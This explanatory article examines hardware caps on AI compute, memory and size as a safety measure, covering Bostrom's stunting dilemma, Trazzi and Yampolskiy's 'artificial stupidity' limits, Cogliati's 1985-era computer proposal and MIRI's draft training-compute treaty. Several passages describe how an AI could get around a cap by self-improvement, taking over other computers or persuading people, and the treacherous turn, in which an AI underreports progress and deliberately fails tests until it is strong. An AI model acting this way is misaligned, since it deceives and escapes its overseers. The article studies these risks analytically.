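# Capping an AI's Compute, Memory or Size, and the Problem of Where to Set the Cap

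## What can be capped, and why the level is hard to set

In AI safety, a cap is a fixed upper limit on an AI system's computation, memory, storage or neural network size. The argument for caps is that machine intelligence requires hardware, so a machine with little hardware should not be intelligent enough to do much harm. Unlike most other proposals for keeping AI safe, a cap doesn't require anybody to understand what goes on inside the system or to give it good goals. Engineers already have to decide how much computation and memory the system gets, and they can choose to give it less.

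Suppose a laboratory wants a system that can design new antibiotics, but worries that a much cleverer one could escape its control. Its engineers have to decide how many chips the system may use, for how many weeks, and with how much memory. Nobody knows at what level danger begins, so they may set the cap too high to protect anyone, or so low that the system cannot design antibiotics.

### The quantities

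Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A network's size is the number of parameters it has. To train a language model, a developer splits a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network guess each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the guesses, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

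Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is a total, like the length of a journey. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine does each second, like its speed. The total spent on making a model is its training compute, and a simple rule gives a good estimate of it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

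*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this as the standard approximation. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good worked example because Meta published figures for it that many developers keep private, though stronger models now exist. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure.

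Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips at once, and each did about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the whole run would take about 67 days without a break. With 8,192 chips, which Meta ran a little more efficiently, it would take about 125 days. A cap on the number of chips, or on FLOP/s, therefore limits how fast a developer can train a model, but a developer willing to wait can still reach the same total. To cap the total, somebody has to count the operations over the whole run.

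Running a trained model also takes computation, called inference compute. Llama 3.1 405B uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, or about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. The computation used to train it would be enough to run it on roughly 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. A developer who obeys a cap on training can still run a great many copies of a model, or let each one reason at length before it answers, unless a separate cap covers inference.

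While a model runs, the computer must keep its parameters somewhere it can read them quickly. The memory they need is the number of parameters times the bits used for each. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes, while a typical high-end server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a way to compress the model to about 551 gigabytes, small enough for that server, without changing its output. Storing each parameter less precisely can save more. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1.5 terabytes as the memory needed for GLM-5.1, an open model with 754 billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter; at 4 bits, the same calculation gives under 400 gigabytes. These figures exclude the memory a model needs for the text it is processing. Some software can also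 keep parts of the model in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the expensive chips.

So capping one of these quantities does not cap the others. The table compares Llama 3.1 405B with OpenAI's GPT-3, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Arcee AI's Trinity Large. The GPT-3 figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for Qwen3-8B and Trinity Large come from *ÜberWeb*. The last column is calculated by multiplication.

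| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Memory for parameters at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 350 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 16 GB |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 800 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 810 GB |

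Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. The rule of six counts only those active parameters, so Trinity Large took about a thirtieth as much computation to train as Llama 3.1 405B, even though it is almost as large. A cap of 100 billion parameters would have ruled out GPT-3 and allowed Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B took more than five times as much computation to train. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed GPT-3 and ruled out Qwen3-8B.

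None of these numbers measures how good a model is. The closest to a general measure during training is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Meta computed it on text the model had not trained on, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and averaging over the whole text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. More compute has usually lowered the loss, along regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* points out that such laws typically predict only the loss, and that predicting a model's score on a particular test takes a further step. Predicting when a model becomes dangerous requires a much larger inference from the loss.

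### Stunting and its dilemma

Caps had a name, stunting, and a well-known objection before any of these models existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible methods for controlling an AI far more intelligent than people into two classes. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, while capability control limits what it can do. Under capability control he listed boxing (shutting the system off from the outside world), incentives, stunting, and tripwires that shut the system down when it does something alarming.

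Nick Bostrom defines stunting as limiting "the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information". His own example is running the AI on hardware that is slow or short of memory, so caps on computation and memory are forms of stunting. He also considered restricting the system's data, but thought this a poor main safeguard. A superintelligence that had only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a good deal about human science, the instruments behind the data and the societies that built them. A hardware limit at least restricts the AI's ability to make such inferences. John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) notes that restricting data also overlaps with boxing.

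Bostrom then posed a dilemma. An AI that is stunted too little might have "the wit to figure out some way to make itself more intelligent", and go on from there to world domination. It could, for instance, write a more efficient version of itself or get hold of computers that the cap does not cover. But if the AI is stunted too much, it is ordinary software, and the laboratory has gained nothing by building it. Even a slightly loose cap can lead to a system far more intelligent than intended, because a system clever enough to get around the cap is no longer limited by it.

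Bostrom gave the dilemma a few lines. He didn't estimate the level at which a cap becomes too tight or too loose, or argue that no level in between would work. Danaher's comment that the right balance "could be pretty tricky" seems a fair summary of what the dilemma shows.

*Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked whether having many abilities at different levels makes an AI easier or harder to stunt by the right amount. Bostrom did not go into this complication. One reader thought it made stunting easier, since each skill could be restricted separately. That may be true for some kinds of stunting, but a cap on hardware is less selective. Removing chips will not by itself produce an AI that is brilliant at chemistry but unable to break into computers.

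Bostrom granted that a heavily stunted AI is safe, but he also objected that other people remain free to build an unstunted one. He most feared an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself in a runaway process. If one laboratory stunts its AI, some other system could set off the explosion, perhaps only slightly later. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control in this respect to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for something better but does not itself solve the problem. The post then suggests that this may be too gloomy, because an AI under control might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one with good goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. That reply depends on the capped AI being useful, so it faces the same dilemma about where to set the cap.

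For these reasons Bostrom saw hardware limits as only an auxiliary method. He thought they could help during development by regulating how fast a system gains ability and letting its makers test it at levels well short of superintelligence.

### The dangerous level and the task level

The dilemma is easier to handle with two symbols. Let the dangerous level, D, be the amount of a resource at which a system first becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Let the task level, T, be the amount of the same resource at which a system first becomes able to do the job its makers want done. A cap C protects people if it lies below D, and leaves the system useful if it is no lower than T. The engineer therefore needs

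T ≤ C < D

and if D is no higher than T, no choice of C will do. Bostrom's two horns are the two ways of missing: C at or above D, and C below T.

Both levels depend on more than the capped resource, including the training data, the algorithms and the tools the system can use. T also differs from job to job. A program that sorts post needs far less of the resource than one that designs antibiotics, so the same cap may be more than enough for the first job and too low for the second.

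An engineer can find T by building a system, checking whether it does the job, and building a bigger one if it doesn't. The failures waste time and money. Engineers find the load a cable will bear in the same way, by loading cables until one snaps. The limit lies between the load that held and the load that snapped the cable, and testing more cables narrows the range. Finding an upper bound on D this way would mean causing the catastrophe. Bostrom called this kind of failure malignant, and observed that it "eliminates the opportunity to try again", so the number of such failures in history will be either zero or one.

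If a system trained with 10^27 FLOP could not have caused a catastrophe, then D for systems of that design is above 10^27, but the trial doesn't show how far above. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer believes D lies between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP and thinks it equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges between them. Training at 10^27 then has a one-in-four chance of reaching D. If that goes well, three ranges remain, so training at 10^28 has a one-in-three chance. If that also goes well, training at 10^29 has a one-in-two chance. The odds worsen after each success because the engineer believes D must lie in one of the remaining ranges. An engineer with other beliefs would get different odds, but the odds for untried levels would still come largely from those beliefs and very little from the trials.

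Even the lower bound is less certain than it sounds, because a system that could cause a catastrophe might not do so when it is first switched on. Bostrom argued that an AI with harmful goals does best by behaving well for as long as people can still stop it. It might underreport its progress and deliberately fail some of the harder tests, then stop pretending once it is strong enough. He called this the treacherous turn, and it means that a laboratory could pass D, see only good behaviour, and move on to the next size up. He added that years of experience could mislead people. As better software reduces crashes among driverless cars, people may conclude that smarter AI is safer, which could be true of every system up to some point and false beyond it.

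This argument assumes that an overshoot may be irreversible, which not everyone accepts. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who saw the problem as ordinary engineering and said people will change an AI's algorithms if they dislike its decisions. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought it paid too little attention to cutting an AI's power, at the power station if necessary. If they are right, an overshoot is like any other accident, and people could find D by testing, as they find a cable's strength by loading it until it breaks. One reader of the post took a middle position, writing that people could stop a runaway AI by switching off the world's computers and power for days, but that millions would die as a result.

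Kelly's evidence was that AIs had not yet made a decision that their makers regretted. But a system too weak to resist correction will always be easy to correct, so the record of such systems is weak evidence about one that could resist. A real chance that pulling the plug will not work when it matters is enough reason not to find D by trial, and the engineer cannot safely test whether it will work either.

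The cap therefore has to be set by something other than plain trial and error, and people have proposed four approaches. Some would limit the machine to about the computation and memory of a human brain, reasoning that people already know how to live with a single human mind. Others would cap everyone's AI training far below the level at which they guess danger begins, and accept losing any useful systems in between. A developer could also start small and scale up in steps, stopping at the first system that solves the task and hoping that this happens below the level at which danger begins. Still others think hardware is the wrong thing to limit, and that developers should measure what each system can do and hold back the ones that show dangerous abilities.

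## The case for holding a machine to human limits

The human brain is the only general intelligence people have experience of living with. One person can do great harm, but nobody has yet taken over the world alone, and other people can usually stop those who try. A machine with no more memory and computation than one person might therefore be no more dangerous than one person. This amounts to a guess that the dangerous level D lies above the resources of a human brain.

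In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Trazzi and Yampolskiy turned this guess into a list of specifications for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. They published a shorter journal version, *Artificial Stupidity*, in 2020.

"Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity" calls an AI artificially stupid at a task when its makers deliberately limit it to match a person's ability. The practice began in chatbot contests and video games. In Turing test contests, judges exchange text with people and machines and try to tell them apart, so programmers make their chatbots produce typing errors. One such program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian with poor English and convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. Video-game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first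 shot so that the player can see where the fire is coming from.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to do something similar for safety, because AI systems that reach human level at a task tend to surpass it soon afterwards. In Go, AI went from strong amateur to superhuman in a few months. But an AGI that only acted human would keep all its other abilities, just as a video game enemy that misses on purpose can still aim perfectly. A limit on hardware is more promising because it restricts what the system can do, not just how it behaves.

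### The hardware limits

Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate how much a person can store by assuming about 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) each, or 5 × 10^14 synapses in total. At one bit per synapse, the brain holds at most about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. They admit that this is rough, because neuroscientists do not know how synapses encode information. Some synapses may hold several bits, and they are not fully independent.

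A storage cap at that level would hardly restrict anyone. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up less than a hundredth of it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimated that this much storage would cost at most $50,000, but they applied a price per gigabyte to a number of gigabits. The correct figure at 2017 prices is about $6,250.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend much less storage than a brain has, around 10^7 bits, or 1.25 megabytes. They attribute this number to Alan Turing, but in the passage they quote, 10^7 bits is what engineers could already build in 1950, and 10^9 bits is enough to do well in the Turing test. Turing was also thinking of a machine that could fool an average interrogator for five minutes, which is much easier than doing everything a person can do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy defend the low figure by suggesting that an AGI might store knowledge far more concisely than a brain does.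 If so, an AGI with as much storage as a person could know far more than a person, and the brain would be a poor guide to where to set the cap.

They set the upper limit at 10 Gb and call anything above it unsafe. The compressed text of English Wikipedia came to about 12 Gb, and they argue that an AGI with permanent access to it would be superintelligent in quality, if not in speed. This claim seems too strong, since a student with an offline copy of Wikipedia is not superintelligent. The limit also wouldn't keep out the articles most useful to a dangerous system, such as those on chemistry and computer security, because they take up a small fraction of the whole.

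The unit matters too, because the paper uses "Gb" loosely. At 4 bits per parameter, the small language model Qwen3-8B needs about 4 gigabytes, or 32 gigabits, so it fits under the limit only if "Gb" means gigabytes.

One objection is that people store much more than 1.25 megabytes just by looking around, since the eye may take in as much as 576 megabits at a glance. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reply that an AGI could use much coarser pictures. An image of 75 by 50 pixels is enough to recognise George W. Bush, so a separate unit could shrink each picture before the AGI stores it.

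Working memory would be smaller still. The psychologist George Miller found that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would give the AGI a short-term memory of only two or three pointers, each a 64-bit address of something in long-term memory, for a total of at most 24 bytes. Today's language models could not work this way, because they use all the text in their context to produce each new token.

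The AGI should also retrieve data from its long-term memory more slowly than a person does. An ordinary computer reads about 10 gigabytes a second from its main memory and 100 megabytes a second from a hard disk. Trazzi and Yampolskiy give no number for the cap, because nobody has a clear estimate of how fast the brain retrieves information. They also have difficulty setting a cap on clock speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor ticks about two billion times. Slowing an ordinary computer to the brain's pace would probably make it too slow to show human-level intelligence in real time, because the brain does an enormous number of things in parallel.

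A cap could also limit operations per second. Bostrom estimates that the brain performs at most about 10^17. At the speed Meta got from its H100 chips, 250 of them would match that. Training Llama 3.1 405B on those 250 chips would take about twelve years, so a cap at this level would be a serious obstacle to training large models. It would do little to restrict a finished one. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so if the chips ran efficiently, 10^17 operations a second would let it read or write over 120,000 tokens a second, far faster than any person can.

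Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that an AGI with a better design than the brain's could do more with the same number of operations, or even with fewer. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and nothing guarantees that it uses its operations efficiently. They conclude that restricting operations is not enough, and that designers must also specify the AGI's algorithms and structure precisely enough to be sure it works more slowly than a person. This requirement removes the main advantage of a cap, which is that nobody has to understand what goes on inside the system.

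### Limits in code

Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest a built-in rule against the AGI changing its own code, or encrypting the code to make changes harder, so that the AGI can't get around the hardware limits by improving itself. The AGI might still persuade a person to make the changes. They answer that an AGI of at most human intelligence would lack the powers of persuasion that Bostrom feared in a superintelligence. But confidence tricksters have only human intelligence and still manipulate people. The answer also depends on the other limits having already worked.

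They would also build in delays. People take about a tenth of a second to process a complex image, and longer to choose when there are more options. Hick's law, a finding from psychology, describes the second effect:

time to choose = a + b × H

Here a and b are constants and H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. With n equally likely options, H is the base-2 logarithm of n, so two options give one bit and eight give three. Apart from the fixed part a, an AGI under this rule would wait three times as long to choose among eight options as between two. Splitting the choice into three smaller ones wouldn't shorten the wait, because their entropies add up to the same total.

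Delays would give people more time to notice what the AGI was doing, although a slowed AGI could still make a good plan. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want an interface that shows which processes are running and how much computation each task took, with logs that the AGI cannot erase.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy's most unusual proposal is to give the AGI human cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement. They list fourteen that might make it safer. The first is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take and what might go wrong with it. They expect it to prevent an AGI from successfully planning a takeover. But the planning fallacy leads people to start projects that they would have rejected with a better estimate. An AGI with this bias might attempt a takeover that an unbiased one would have judged hopeless, and a failed attack on a power grid could still kill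 many people. At best, an early failure might warn everyone in time. The bias could also cause harm without any hostile intent, for example if an AGI in charge of maintenance at a chemical plant left too little time for repairs.

Conservatism, another bias on the list, is the tendency to revise one's beliefs too little in light of new evidence. They expect this bias to make the AGI keep its initial values and "not become evil". But it would preserve bad initial values just as well, and it would make the AGI slower to recognise its own mistakes.

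The spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others are watching them, looks more useful. An AGI with this bias would behave similarly whether or not anyone was supervising it. This would help against the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only while people can stop it. Yet Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest preventing the AGI from knowing that anyone is observing it. Designers would have to choose one measure, since an AGI that is unaware of being watched cannot also overestimate how many people are watching.

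A better argument for biases comes from research they cite on error management, which found that people lean towards the less harmful of two mistakes even when this makes them wrong more often. Someone worried about infection will avoid many healthy people, and is better off for it. An AGI with the same leaning might refuse any action that could do irreversible damage. But it would need to know which mistakes are more harmful, so its safety would depend on good judgement rather than on limited ability.

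Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of these biases lead to irrational behaviour and say designers should add them with caution. They give no method for building the biases into a neural network, and the journal version omits the list.

They acknowledge several weaknesses in their approach. It assumes that the first AGI will be a set of neural networks imitating the parts of the brain, and human limits may mean little for a machine of another design. Preventing self-improvement might be very difficult, and might conflict with corrigibility, the property of letting people correct the system, because its makers cannot repair code that nobody can change. They accept that the approach cannot produce a safe superintelligence. Most damagingly, they admit that an AI under such heavy constraints may not be able to show general intelligence at all, which in the terms of the dilemma means that their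 cap may lie below the task level T.

### Computers as weak as those of 1985

Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, would set the limit far lower, and for everybody. Trazzi and Yampolskiy use the brain to estimate how much hardware might be safe, but Cogliati argues that hardware comparable to the brain is already dangerous, because the brain shows that this much is enough for general intelligence. He had explained most of his reasoning in an earlier post, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

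Cogliati's model is nuclear engineering. People can handle uranium safely because they have a theory of how much they can bring together before a chain reaction starts. With a similar theory for AI, they could work out from any computer's design, speed, memory and running time whether a dangerous AGI could run on it. Since nobody has such a theory, Cogliati looks for computers at either extreme, where he thinks the answer is clear.

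Cogliati asks the reader to imagine that astronomers find a damaged alien spacecraft carrying computer programs and instructions for building computers to run them. Nobody knows what the programs do. How powerful a computer could safely run them? This is a much harder test than asking whether today's programmers could build an AGI on a given machine, because the alien programs might be better than anything people know how to write. Even a short program could be dangerous. Cogliati guesses that 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) of code could hold both a simple simulation of classical physics and software to train a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Safety would therefore have to come from limiting the computer's memory and speed.

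He thinks an AGI could escape by manipulating people, by manipulating its physical surroundings, or by taking over other computers. The first requires fluent language, and the second some ability to simulate the world. He argues that a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 KiB of memory, has room for neither.

A typical person knows about 20,000 words. An uncompressed list of just 10,000 English words takes up 75,880 bytes, which is already too large, and it contains no meanings. Language programs often represent a word's meaning as a vector, a list of perhaps 100 numbers. Even at one byte per number, vectors for 1,000 words need 100,000 bytes.

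For the simulation, Cogliati takes a cube of molecules, ten along each side. Each of the 1,000 molecules needs three vectors of three numbers, at four bytes per number, and the program must store a beginning state and an end state:

1,000 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72,000 bytes

A simulation of a thousand molecules also slightly exceeds 64 KiB, though a programmer could make it fit by storing the numbers less precisely. But a thousand molecules is far too few to simulate anything useful to an escaping AGI. A stronger objection is that an AGI could do damage without simulating molecules, just as a burglar can break into a house with only a rough idea of how doors work.

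The argument about language is more convincing, and Cogliati thinks someone could extend it to 512 KiB. That much memory would hold vectors for about 5,000 words and nothing else. SHRDLU, an early program that conversed about toy blocks, needed roughly the same amount and knew fewer than 500 words.

Neither calculation covers the third escape route. Computer viruses have spread between machines for decades without fluent language or a model of physics, and an AGI could use the machines it took over to run a larger version of itself. Cogliati's claim of near-certain safety therefore applies only to a Commodore 64 with no network connection. He would also be wary of letting the computer control a disk drive, because a program can use a disk as slow extra memory.

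He then ranks more powerful machines. The last column of the table is calculated by division.

| Computer | Memory | Speed | Cogliati's judgement | Speed relative to Commodore 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25 kFLOP/s | Almost certainly safe on its own | 1 |
| Cray-1 (1975 supercomputer) | 8 MiB | 160 MFLOP/s | Probably safe from accidental AGI | 6,400 |
| Raspberry Pi 4B (small hobby computer) | 4 GiB | 13.5 GFLOP/s | Unknown; thousands together probably dangerous | 540,000 |
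| IBM's Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 80 teraFLOP/s | Probably dangerous | 3.2 × 10^9 |
| Top-ten supercomputer (2023) | 1,000 TiB | 60 petaFLOP/s | Almost certainly dangerous | 2.4 × 10^12 |

The evidence for the Cray-1 is that people have had such machines for nearly half a century without creating an AGI. By the late 1990s, ordinary desktop computers were as fast. Cogliati adds that a fruit fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses, has similar memory and in some sense more computing power, and evolution has not made it generally intelligent. This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one about the Commodore 64, because it shows only that nobody stumbled on an AGI using the methods of the time. Better methods might do more with the same machine.

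His case for calling Watson dangerous underestimates the compute needed to train a large language model. He writes that Google trained LaMDA, a language model with 137 billion parameters, at 123 teraFLOP/s for 57.7 days, so Watson could have done it in under a year. Those figures imply a total of about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, but GPT-3, which is only slightly larger, took about 500 times as much. The 123 teraFLOP/s is probably the speed of one chip in a large cluster. Training a model like GPT-3 on Watson would take more than a century. Watson could run a model of LaMDA's size, however. It has ample memory for the parameters and, at two operations per parameter for each token, could in principle produce nearly 300 tokens a second. If such a model were dangerous, Watson would be dangerous too, because it could run the model.

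Cogliati bases his highest threshold, 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, on an estimate of the brain's speed. He assumes that the brain has 100 trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. He thinks a machine three times as fast could use better algorithms than the brain's and become much more intelligent than a person. His threshold is below the 10^17 FLOP/s that Trazzi and Yampolskiy give as the brain's maximum, so a machine capped at that maximum could be one that Cogliati considers almost certainly dangerous.

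Dividing the speed at the top of the ladder by the speed at the bottom gives the range of his uncertainty:

(60 × 10^15) ÷ (25 × 10^3) = 2.4 × 10^12

For memory, the corresponding factor is about 1.7 × 10^10. The engineer in the earlier example could place D only within a range of four orders of magnitude. Cogliati's range for compute spans more than twelve and includes practically every computer now in use. He grants that such a safety margin might seem excessive, but does not know how to reduce it. In his 2025 post he put the upper end at about one exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s), which widens the range to a factor of 4 × 10^13.

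He does suggest some safe experiments. Researchers could find the weakest computer that can still play chess or Go at an expert level. They could also measure how much computation a program needs to design a self-copying machine inside a simple simulated world whose rules it has not seen before. Such results would show how much good programming can get out of a small machine, but a theory would still have to connect them to the amount of hardware needed to threaten people.

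Even the upper end is less secure than "almost certainly dangerous" suggests. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips that together ran at about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, over a hundred times the speed at the top of the ladder, without causing a catastrophe. Cogliati could reply that he is describing what the right program could do on such hardware, and that Meta did not have that program. He offers two explanations for why powerful computers have not already led to disaster. The first, that people knew less about AI until recently, is plausible. The second is survivorship bias, meaning that only people in worlds without a disaster are around to discuss the question. But those people would also see no disaster if the computers were harmless, so survivorship bias gives no reason to think the computers are dangerous.

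### Joining small computers together

People can get around a limit on individual computers by connecting several of them. About 6,000 Raspberry Pis match Watson's speed and have more total memory. Cogliati therefore thinks the legal limit should be at least a thousand times lower than the level believed to be dangerous.

Setting the limit a thousand times below the dangerous level may not be enough. If danger began at Watson's 80 teraFLOP/s, the limit for one computer would be 80 gigaFLOP/s. Someone who linked as many of these computers as Meta linked chips would have about 1.3 petaFLOP/s, sixteen times the dangerous level. Slow connections between the computers would waste some of that speed, but the limit's effectiveness would then depend on how well people can network computers, which may improve.

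Joining machines together also creates a problem for the milder proposal. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that Bostrom described a collective form of superintelligence made up of many smaller minds, but the hardware limits they propose deal mainly with speed. Cogliati, who posts on LessWrong as jrincayc, points out that some supercomputers use 20 megawatts of power, while a brain uses about 20 watts. If computers became as energy-efficient as brains, one such supercomputer could run the equivalent of a million brains. Even if people know how to live with one human mind in a machine, they don't know how to live with a million that share their thoughts almost instantly. So a cap on each system would also require a cap on the number of copies.

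Because small computers can be joined, Cogliati's plan has to cover nearly all of them. He would phase out the factories that make advanced chips and remove the powerful chips that already exist, though he expects this might create a black market. Consumers could have 512 KiB of memory, 10 MFLOP/s and one or two 720 KiB floppy disks. The memory and two disks add up to 1,952 KiB of rewritable storage, just under the 2 MiB that he considers very likely safe. People who accepted restrictions on what they ran could have a licensed machine with 1 GiB of memory and 1 GFLOP/s, for work other than AI research. He says he would gladly trade in his own computer if that removed the threat from AI and nuclear weapons. Most people would presumably need stronger evidence than these calculations before doing the same, since the plan would mean giving up useful AI and almost everything else modern computers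 do.

In a later post, *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati considered a case in which lowering the cap could make things worse. An AGI that avoids harming others probably needs more hardware than one that ignores them, since it has more to work out. If the cap lies between the two amounts, people can still build an AGI, but only a harmful one. One reader objected that if the cap is high enough to allow a superintelligence, everyone dies anyway, however much hardware a harmless one would need. Cogliati replied that the gap matters if there is a real chance of survival, such as 10%. The reader answered that the odds of a superintelligence turning out well by chance are infinitesimal.

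Cogliati is right that the gap matters if the chance of survival is real, but a lower cap should also make it less likely that anyone builds an AGI. Suppose that under a loose cap, someone has a 50% chance of building one, and any AGI built has a 90% chance of being harmful. The risk of a harmful AGI is then 45%. Under a tighter cap that falls in the gap, any AGI would be harmful, so the risk equals the chance that someone builds one. The tighter cap is still safer if it brings that chance below 45%.

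## The case for a low cap on all AI training

Cogliati would take away almost every computer now in use. Most people who want a low cap would leave ordinary computers alone and limit only AI training, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips. Since nobody knows the dangerous level D, they want all training to stop well short of any amount that might reach it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan of this kind. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, and contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stay in force until people know how to develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The draft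 defines superintelligence as an AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

### MIRI's limits

Under the agreement, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set this limit slightly below the compute developers were using to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B took nearly forty times the limit. Even Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, would have been illegal to train, because a model with 8 billion parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 21 trillion tokens and Alibaba used 36 trillion.

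A developer would need permission for any training run that used between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to show inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. Models of that size have so far appeared harmless, and reaching 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, so hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident. By monitoring runs above the threshold, inspectors could also see whether training methods were improving despite the agreement and decide when to lower the limits.

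A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers the further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could no longer stop people from using the released models, but they could still prevent large changes to them, because such changes require many chips.

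The agreement also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 chip provides. Scher and colleagues assume, optimistically, that each chip does about 10^15 operations a second in training, so 16 of them do 1.6 × 10^16. The time they would need to reach the ban is

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

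Training would take about five years at the speed Meta got from its chips. Either delay is long enough to make secret training impractical. The limit would affect few private owners, since 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of under 100 to be quite difficult to find.

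Joining small computers together is a danger here too. Ten groups of 16 chips, training one model over the internet, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if the connections didn't slow them down. This would be illegal, because the agreement counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to notice it.

### From ignorance to a low number

Scher and colleagues say that "nobody knows what scale of training" would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They would rather limit what a system can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They think it would be too late to act once a dangerous model appeared, because people could run it without further training and governments would have to control how everybody uses their chips.

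They infer a low cap from the difference between the two possible mistakes. If the cap is too low, people lose some useful systems for a time and can raise it later. If it is too high, there may be nobody left to lower it. Raising a cap from C to a higher level C′ is therefore worthwhile only if

extra benefit > P(C < D ≤ C′) × cost of the catastrophe

where P is the probability that danger begins somewhere between the two levels. Suppose the probability is just one in a hundred, and the catastrophe is human extinction. The benefits would then have to be worth more than about 80 million lives, a hundredth of the people now alive, before counting anybody who might have lived later.

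This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it gives no obvious point at which to stop lowering the cap. Someone can always imagine a small chance that danger begins a little lower, which is how Cogliati arrived at the Commodore 64. Scher and colleagues stop at 10^24 because people have already trained and used models at around that level, and those models appeared safe. Barring a treacherous turn, that experience gives a rough lower bound on D for the methods of 2025.

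Scher and colleagues could have used the same evidence to justify a higher cap, since Llama 3.1 405B hasn't caused a catastrophe either. They set it lower because training methods may improve. Governments might take years to adopt the agreement, and by then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could be much more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025. The draft treaty lets its technical body change the limits, and the body's director could change them immediately for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

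A cap on new training leaves existing models running, so it protects people only if those models are safe. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was reasonable to assume, because the AIs of that summer did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That has since become harder to assume. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (December 2026), OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking. If governments adopted the agreement now, companies could keep running Astra under supervision.

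### Why the agreement restricts research

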